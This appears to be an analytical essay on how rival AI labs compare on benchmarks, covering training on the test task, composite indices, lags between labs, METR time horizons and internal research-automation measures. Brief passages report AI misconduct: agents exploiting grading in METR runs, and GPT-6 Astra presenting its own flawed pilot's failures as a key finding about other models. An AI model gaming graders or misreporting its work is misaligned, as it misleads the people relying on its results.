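The author showed the pattern to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models furthest towards the agentic end were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five at the other end were all OpenAI's.

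This second dimension was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Many scores were also missing, and the author filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are. The contrast is dated, since Claude Opus 5's full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems suggest that Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at opposite ends here, yet Raman and colleagues found that the two had similar profiles on Arena. Both results can be right, since how similar two labs look depends on the skills measured, and the Arena categories in that study cover neither vision nor operating a computer.

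### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

The essay describes two possible reasons for the large main dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can only raise that ability, and doing so lifts every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Models still improve at nearly everything because customers want many skills and developers pay for all of them.

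AI ability has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a lab in the deep world spends 30 units on general ability and gains 10 points each in coding, mathematics and vision, while a lab in the contingent world spends 10 units on each skill and makes the same gains. Their scores would differ only if both labs stopped working on vision specifically, because vision would keep improving in the deep world but stall in the contingent one.

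The author thinks "Claudiness" is a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Labs' heavy spending on specialised practice tasks is better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy tasks for each industry if any hard task improved everything. But the gains from these tasks may still spread widely.

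Benchmark steering matters far more in the contingent world, where every "percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for" and someone has to choose which improvements to pursue. A famous test or a large customer could influence that choice. In the deep world, a lab that aimed at a coding test would end up with much the same model as one that aimed at a mathematics test.

### Coding and science scores from ten labs

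Differences between labs could show how much choice they have. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, paired each model's coding score on SWE-bench Verified with its science score on GPQA Diamond. The data cover 34 models that ten labs released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72, and the line that best fitted them was:

predicted GPQA Diamond score = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score + 46.4

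For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in coding and 91.3% in science, slightly above the science score of about 88% that the line predicts from its coding score.

Amin also fitted a separate line for each lab with enough models. The slope is the number of points a lab's science score rose for each point gained in coding. It ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, and Amin treats this fivefold difference as a measure of how good each lab's training recipe is.

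The slopes can't support that conclusion, because half of the ten labs have only one model in the data and a single point can greatly change a line fitted to four or five.

| Lab | Models | Published slope | One change | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.15 | Leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oldest model | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0.23 | Correct two GPQA Diamond scores | 0.67 |

The DeepSeek correction is necessary because Amin lists scores from the wrong test. The 66.2% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3 are MMLU-Pro scores in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The models scored 41.3% and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond. With both changes, DeepSeek's slope is steeper than Google's.

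The same error explains one of the study's main findings about labs' choices. Amin says DeepSeek turned from reasoning to coding over four releases, with a swing of 15.9 points relative to the line. When the error is corrected and the line is refitted, DeepSeek-V2.5 and the much later V3.2 are both about 5 points below the line, so there is no such turn. The correction also raises the overall correlation to about 0.82.

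Anthropic's lean towards coding is more reliable. Seven of its eight models are below the line with or without the correction, which agrees with "Claudiness". But the size of the lean is uncertain, because the settings a lab chooses can change a model's position considerably. In Amin's table, GPT-5.4 scores 84.2% on GPQA Diamond at its standard setting and 92.0% with the most computing power, with the same coding score for both. The study also describes Anthropic as swinging from coding back to reasoning between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet is a mid-sized model and Opus a large one, so the difference may reflect size more than a change of emphasis.

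Like Epoch AI's median, the overall correlation comes largely from comparing old models with new ones. Among the 15 models in Amin's table that scored above 75% in coding, the correlation with science is almost exactly zero. Adding the next three models, which scored between 73% and 75%, raises it to about 0.4. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the range of scores is narrow, and the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified push the top scores closer together. Still, the correlation of 0.72 is little help in judging whether the better of two current rivals at coding is also better at science.

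Amin tested the method on five models released after the main data, and all five scored within the predicted range. That range extends 16 points either side of the prediction. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.7 was 91.3%, so any score from about 75% upwards would have passed.

More models and cleaner data would improve the estimates, but they wouldn't show why the two scores rise together. Labs widely advertised their scores on both tests during this period. A lab that trained its models for each test separately would produce the same upward line as one whose models had improved in general ability.

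### Giving every model the same practice

One way around this problem is to change how much training the models have had on the test task and then retest them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

"Training on the test task" refers to any practice that draws on knowledge of a test during training. Unlike contamination, it exposes the model to the same kind of question but not to the test questions themselves. Some developers have described such practices openly. Alibaba's Qwen team included instructions and answers in the pre-training data. Google and Meta chose the data mix for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing how different mixes scored on benchmarks. This is direct evidence that benchmark scores influenced what went into models, at least at those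 two companies.

A lab can go further and select pre-training data to match benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the closest tenth. It is unclear whether any frontier lab selects data this way.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers began to report these practices.
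2. They compared the two groups' scores, allowing for the computing power that each model's developer had used in pre-training.
3. They gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for one benchmark, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for another.
4. They tested all the models again.

The newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

| Test | Newer models' lead before equal practice | Lead after equal practice |
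|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The remaining leads were too small to distinguish from zero. Older models had gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty. Some of the older models had risen from the level of random guessing.

To test this explanation, the team tried to recreate the advantage by giving the practice to copies of the older models, then compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, about the same as the newer models' lead. When both groups then received further practice, the lead disappeared again.

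Another check changed only the form of the questions. Evaluators normally score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, without showing the model a list of options. They measure which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models had evidently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, though their knowledge had not necessarily improved.

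Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the research model Pythia, but afterwards all three scored about the same for a given amount of computing power.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't think anyone can stop labs from preparing for tests. They compare this preparation to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which organisers let every athlete do. Practice also has some value, because a model that interprets questions correctly is more useful than one that doesn't.

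The experiment provides evidence that correlations can't, because the researchers controlled the practice themselves. The results show that emphasis can produce most of an apparent advantage on particular tests. They don't show that benchmarks motivated the emphasis, since a company might include questions and answers in its training data simply because customers want to ask its model questions. The experiment is also dated. The models were small by current standards, most of them had no training in long reasoning, and labs have largely stopped advertising MMLU and GSM8K.

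### Newer experiments with equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested whether the benchmarks then ranked the models more similarly.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs of models, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

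In Zhang and colleagues' principal component analysis, the main dimension's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Among Qwen models alone, the main dimension's share reached 93%. Much of the apparent difference in models' strengths and weaknesses therefore came from differences in preparation.

What remained looks like general ability. Models pre-trained with more computing power scored higher on the main dimension. The team also measured how well models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (0.78). Practice can't have created that agreement, because the text ranking was taken before any practice.

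This supports the deep world more than "Claudiness" supports the contingent one, but each of the 24 scores came from a different copy of the model that had practiced separately for that test. General ability determined how well a model did after equal practice, and practice determined how much of that ability appeared in the score. If frontier models behave the same way, both explanations are partly right. Rivals with similar computing power would have similar potential in most skills, but their published scores would still depend on which skills they had chosen to prepare.

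The largest of the 61 models had 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were older multiple-choice tests. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied models closer to today's reasoning models. These were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason about mathematics. In published results, the further-trained versions of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the original.

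Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same short preparation. Each model first practised on one problem with a known answer, which taught it the expected format. It then wrote several answers to each benchmark question, and the training rewarded the most common one, so the model never saw the official answers. This nearly closed the gap. To check that the models hadn't just adapted to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel held back half of one test, and models did almost equally well on the unseen half.

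They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the same kind of training several of the improved versions had received. The original model may have learned to reason better during the preparation instead of showing an ability it already had. The 27-point gap also combined results from different papers, so different test conditions may explain some of it.

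One version, which DeepSeek had distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead after equal practice. Distillation seems to have given it an ability that a little practice can't. Labs can also distil each other's models, so rivals can gain real ability together without sharing a target.

### Testing general ability at the frontier

Researchers can't repeat these experiments on most frontier models because the models are closed. The Epoch AI essay suggests looking for a new test of something unusual and checking whether general capability predicts the results. If it does, models that are better overall are also better at things nobody prepared them for.

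Such a test is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what labs have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The author also suspects that the tests that get the most attention are those the best models do badly on, so a test of a skill that improved without any special work might never become well known.

When it was new, Terminal-Bench-Science came fairly close to separating general ability from chosen emphasis, because it probably appeared too late to influence Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra much. General ability could explain their large gains on it, but so could training on similar work, since labs had been training agents to run commands and write code for years before it appeared. A new test of a skill that no lab sells or trains models for would be more informative, if its designers kept the tasks private until several labs had released new models.

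## Time lags on composite indices and what a near-tie leaves out

Because a composite index combines many benchmarks, it can track rival labs for years, even as individual tests become saturated. Two are widely used, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Recently, the second lab to reach a given score has done so within about two months of the first. However, models with almost the same score can differ a good deal in what they do well, what they cost and which questions they get wrong.

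### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Models rarely all take the same tests. To compare them anyway, Epoch AI uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores:

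expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

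The formula also shows what a small lead on the index means for scores on a single test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in September 2026. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and ARC-AGI's slope, they should score about 55% and 45%. With WeirdML's slope, the scores would be 52% and 48%.

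A test has most influence on the estimates for models near its difficulty, and very little once all the leaders score close to 100%. These weights aren't set by hand, but Epoch AI does choose the tests (41, according to its *Overview*). It looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and takes some scores from developers' own reports. A lab that trains for popular tests can therefore raise its index score too. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do it more aggressively. If so, their models are further behind than the index suggests.

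### How version 5 changed what Artificial Analysis rewards

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its composite index in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, has nine tests in four categories worth 25% each.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) 15%, AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) 5%, GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) 5% |
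| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, the hard part of CritPt v2 (research-level physics) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A lab that gains 10 points on Terminal-Bench-Science gains 1.5 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Ten more points on AIME 2025 add nothing, because the index no longer includes it. Tests in which models can use tools make up 70% of the index's weight, and tests with private questions, which labs can't practise on directly, make up 60%. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on how rarely a model makes up an answer, so a lab can also gain by training its model to decline questions it can't answer.

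The index was quite different less than a year earlier. Aigazine, a news site, names nine of the ten tests in version 3.0, including AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, the four most popular benchmarks of 2025. None of the nine remains in the same form in version 5.0. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 removed AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks. If labs aim for high scores on this index, these changes have pushed them away from exam questions and towards long tasks with tools.

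Replacing tests can also create or break a tie. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 73 points on version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led alone with 51 on version 4.0. In September 2026, a lead became a tie instead. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, found that most comparisons quoted a 66–61 win for Fable 5.1 from an outdated version, although the models were tied at 53 on the version then current.

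### The months between labs

The table shows how many months after the first lab later labs reached the same score. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, so each row uses only one version. The first row instead uses a single test, AIME 2024, to cover the period when reasoning models first appeared.

| Measure and score | First lab | Second lab | Third lab | First open-weight model |
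|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 74% | OpenAI, September 2024 | About 4 | 5 or less | About 4 |
| Intelligence Index v3.0, 73 | Google, November 2025 | 0.8 | None before v4.0 | None before v4.0 |
| Intelligence Index v4.0, 51 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 2.3 or less | Under 6 | Under 6 |
| Intelligence Index v4.0, 57 | Google, February 2026 | 2.3 or less | 3.6 or less | More than 3.5 |

Several entries are upper limits on the lag because they depend on a ranking from June 7, 2026, reproduced in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and a model in that ranking may have come out weeks earlier. By June 7, eight labs had reached 51 points, the score with which GPT-5.2 had led the field. One of the eight was DeepSeek, with the open-weight V4 Pro.

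The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released by the end of March, scored 56.8 and just missed the threshold in the last row. If it counted, OpenAI would have been at most 1.4 months behind Google instead of about two. The effect is larger on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic reached 164 on September 1, two days before OpenAI passed that score. With a threshold of 166, OpenAI was ahead by more than two months, because it reached that score on September 3 and Anthropic's next chance to match it was Fable 5.2 in November.

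The lag between the first lab and the second has probably shrunk since 2024, from about four months to around two or less. The evidence isn't strong, since the earliest figure comes from one mathematics exam at a time when rivals had to learn a new training method. The figures for third labs and open-weight models are too imprecise to show a trend.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. The team chose a set of benchmarks for each era and ran most of the tests itself. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model halved. However, three eras give only two comparisons, and the team chose the benchmarks partly by taste.

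Matching the first closed model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 on AIME in January 2025, but OpenAI had announced o3 the month before. So open models could match each breakthrough sooner and still remain just as far behind the best closed model.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, rivals catch up mainly by working out the leading lab's methods, reproducing them and sometimes distilling its models. On this account, a shorter lag indicates faster copying, which could happen with or without a shared benchmark.

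Release dates, like the Olympiad announcements, show only when the public learned of an ability. If one lab reaches a score a month before its rival but spends three months longer on safety tests, it will appear two months behind.

A gap in scores can also be converted into time. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025), a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is worth about seven weeks, although the two models came out two days apart. This figure is approximate because Epoch AI's estimates have margins of error and shift slightly whenever it adds data.

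### Near-ties on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also calculates its index separately for mathematics and software engineering, and these narrower scores show some of what a near-tie leaves out. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Lee, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

Benchmarks tend to leave out some demands of real work because they are hard to mark automatically. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on five categories of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research projects and analysing data. Staff marked the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and handing over the task would be acceptable only at 100%.

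In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style to work from. It did well enough at one basic charting task, though, that the team removed the task from the test and partly automated it.

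The two companies' next models were again roughly level on the capabilities index, but were no longer level on the work tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

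A 17-point gap is large, but it comes from a small set of tasks at one research organisation, whose staff marked the results. With five equally weighted categories, as in October, a 17-point average lead could come from a 17-point lead in every category, or from an 85-point lead in one and ties in the rest. The gap is a good reason to distrust the near-tie on the index, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

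Another test of professional work put the two in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being weak at software engineering. Each field had about 19 tasks on average, so the rankings within fields are uncertain. Still, a customer who relied on only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model.

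Index scores also leave out cost. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same price per token, but Le Recul found that one cost twice as much as the other on the same task. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index with 65 points and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

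### Similar accuracy, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that top models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38% of the questions in standard benchmarks. Researchers who use such models to label data can reach materially different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

These findings are compatible with the results of a December 2025 benchmark of scientific-discovery tasks, even though models from different labs made highly correlated errors on it. For example, two models could each get 80 of 100 questions right and give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

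| | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Partly shared errors | 12 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Identical errors | 20 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the models disagree on 16% of the questions, the bottom of the range in *Benchmark Illusion*, yet they share 12 of their 20 errors. The top of the range leaves less room for shared errors. Two models that are each 81% accurate can disagree on at most 38% of questions, and only if they share no errors. A pair that disagrees that often and still shares many errors must be less accurate. The type of question also matters, and models may well agree more on discovery tasks than on exam questions.

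Some of the agreement and disagreement comes from the questions themselves. Every model tends to fail on hard questions. If the two models above each got all of 50 easy questions right and 60% of 50 hard ones right, with unrelated errors on the hard ones, their errors across all 100 questions would still have a correlation of 0.25.

Some disagreement between rival models reflects ambiguous questions rather than differences in ability. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and several people labelled the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with one person was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed, but 0.66 where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided those two people.

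When rival models share more errors than question difficulty explains, shared data is at least as likely a cause as shared tests. Labs train on much of the same public web, so a false claim that many sites repeat can reach all their models. A model distilled from a rival's answers can pick up the rival's mistakes. A faulty answer key can also make models that answered correctly appear to share an error, as probably happened with some chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

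Shared tests would more plausibly leave rival models weak at the same skills. If no popular benchmark rewarded planning experiments, all the labs' models might plan badly, but there would be no particular reason for their mistakes to match. Researchers could distinguish the two by counting how often two models fail the same question and, separately, how often they give the same wrong answer. They could also compare models from before and after a benchmark became popular. Errors that rival models already shared before then can't have come from training for that test.

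## Tests of AI research ability

A lab whose models speed up its own research can build the next model sooner, so AI research is the skill that most affects whether rivals stay level. General benchmark scores are a poor measure of this skill. For example, the near-tie on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 doesn't show how much each model helped its developer's researchers.

The nearest thing to a common scale is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

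### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has more than 200 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some come from RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
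2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it exploited the grading instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people need.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form, where the steepness determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

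chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^steepness)

Take an invented model with a time horizon of 2 hours and a steepness of 1.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is 2 hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Both numbers measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

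A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Estimates for rival labs

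The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used one set of 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the one for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
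| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic look close throughout 2025, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how close. The top of Opus 4.5's interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so the interval for this one model covers about nine months of progress. (Comparing two models is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both attempt the same tasks.)

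A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 2.3 hours on METR's earlier task set and 3.6 hours on the newer one, a rise of 55% with no change to the model.

The dates on which METR publishes its estimates don't show which lab is ahead. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, yet METR published its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro 46 days after its estimate for Opus 4.5. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models. In May 2026 it had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

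By then the test was also running out of hard tasks. It had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long software engineering tasks at least once. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks for its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, so the last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others.

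### Tests that set research problems

Time horizons cover a good deal of ordinary programming. Other tests ask an agent to carry out research itself.

In AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes, an agent gets a training dataset, a set of test inputs and 24 hours on one H200, a powerful AI chip. It has to think of an approach, write the code without a starting version, train a model and submit that model's predictions. The benchmark then compares the result with the best published one:

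score = (φ(result) − φ(worst result)) / (φ(best published result) − φ(worst result))

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect result|

The logarithm gives more credit for improvements near perfection. Suppose the worst agent reaches 50% accuracy and the best published method reaches 95%. An agent with 80% accuracy scores 0.40, one with 90% scores 0.70, and one with 95% scores 1. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore adds 0.30 to the score, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds 0.40.

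In AIRS-Bench, "worst result" means the worst among the agents tested, so adding a very weak agent raises the score of every other agent that falls short of the published record. Two labs that ran the benchmark separately could therefore report different scores for equally good work.

*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) sets nine goals, each to make a language model more efficient in some way without letting its quality drop too far. Ideas that an agent finds while pursuing one goal can serve as starting points for another. The benchmark covers only research on language models and doesn't measure scientific novelty.

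Both tests give the agent a goal and a number to improve. Deciding what is worth studying is much harder to grade, and METR has started to test it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

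METR's older tasks are too easy to separate the best models, and its evaluation-design task is too hard. Rival models tie on both, so neither shows which lab's model is better at AI research. Epoch AI's trial using its own staff's work did separate Claude Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra, but it covered only a few kinds of research task.

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes AI models. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, and both models were Anthropic's. The same design would work for comparing rival labs' models, and random assignment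 would rule out better researchers at one lab as the reason for a difference.

### What labs measure inside their own walls

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set public milestones for automating AI research, but the milestones measure different things.

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions: Anthropic's models must be improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. By early November, the company wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

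OpenAI set a goal for what its system could do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A lab could have an automated intern and still progress no faster than before, for instance because it lacked the chips to test the intern's ideas. The two companies' announcements can't show which is further along.

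OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure counts running time, including agents working in parallel, and doesn't mean the agents did the work of three people. A company could raise the figure by running its agents longer for the same result.

OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), adds results from real work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

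Google has begun to publish something similar. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal task horizons at 80% success with an estimate of 26.7 hours, which Naam derived by converting Epoch AI's index into METR's units. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

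Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. The messiness of real work probably explains much of the gap, but requiring an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time must be far longer than 12 minutes.

Some of the real tasks may also be impossible, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented model above, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5.

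The 3-minute difference between OpenAI and Google means very little for the same reason. Each company measures its own staff's tasks, and one may give its agents harder work.

| Measure | Who chooses the material | Does it allow a comparison between labs? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | METR, with the same tasks for everyone | Roughly, for released models that METR has tested |
| AIRS-Bench | The benchmark's designers | Yes, if one team tests all the models |
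| Internal task horizons | Each lab, from its own work | No |
| Agent-workdays | Each lab, from its own records | No |
| Internal capability indices | Each lab | Only between models on the same lab's index |

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's version, AECI, has been rising about 29 points a year. On Epoch AI's public version, OpenAI gained about 14 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may be progressing faster, or its index may have a wider scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises another possibility, that Anthropic works harder on the benchmarks it uses internally and so scores higher on them than in Epoch AI's independent tests.

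### A shared limit that could change methods

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for labs. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own curve and explaining the drawbacks.

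One drawback is that companies' loss figures can't be compared directly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, explains that each lab measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
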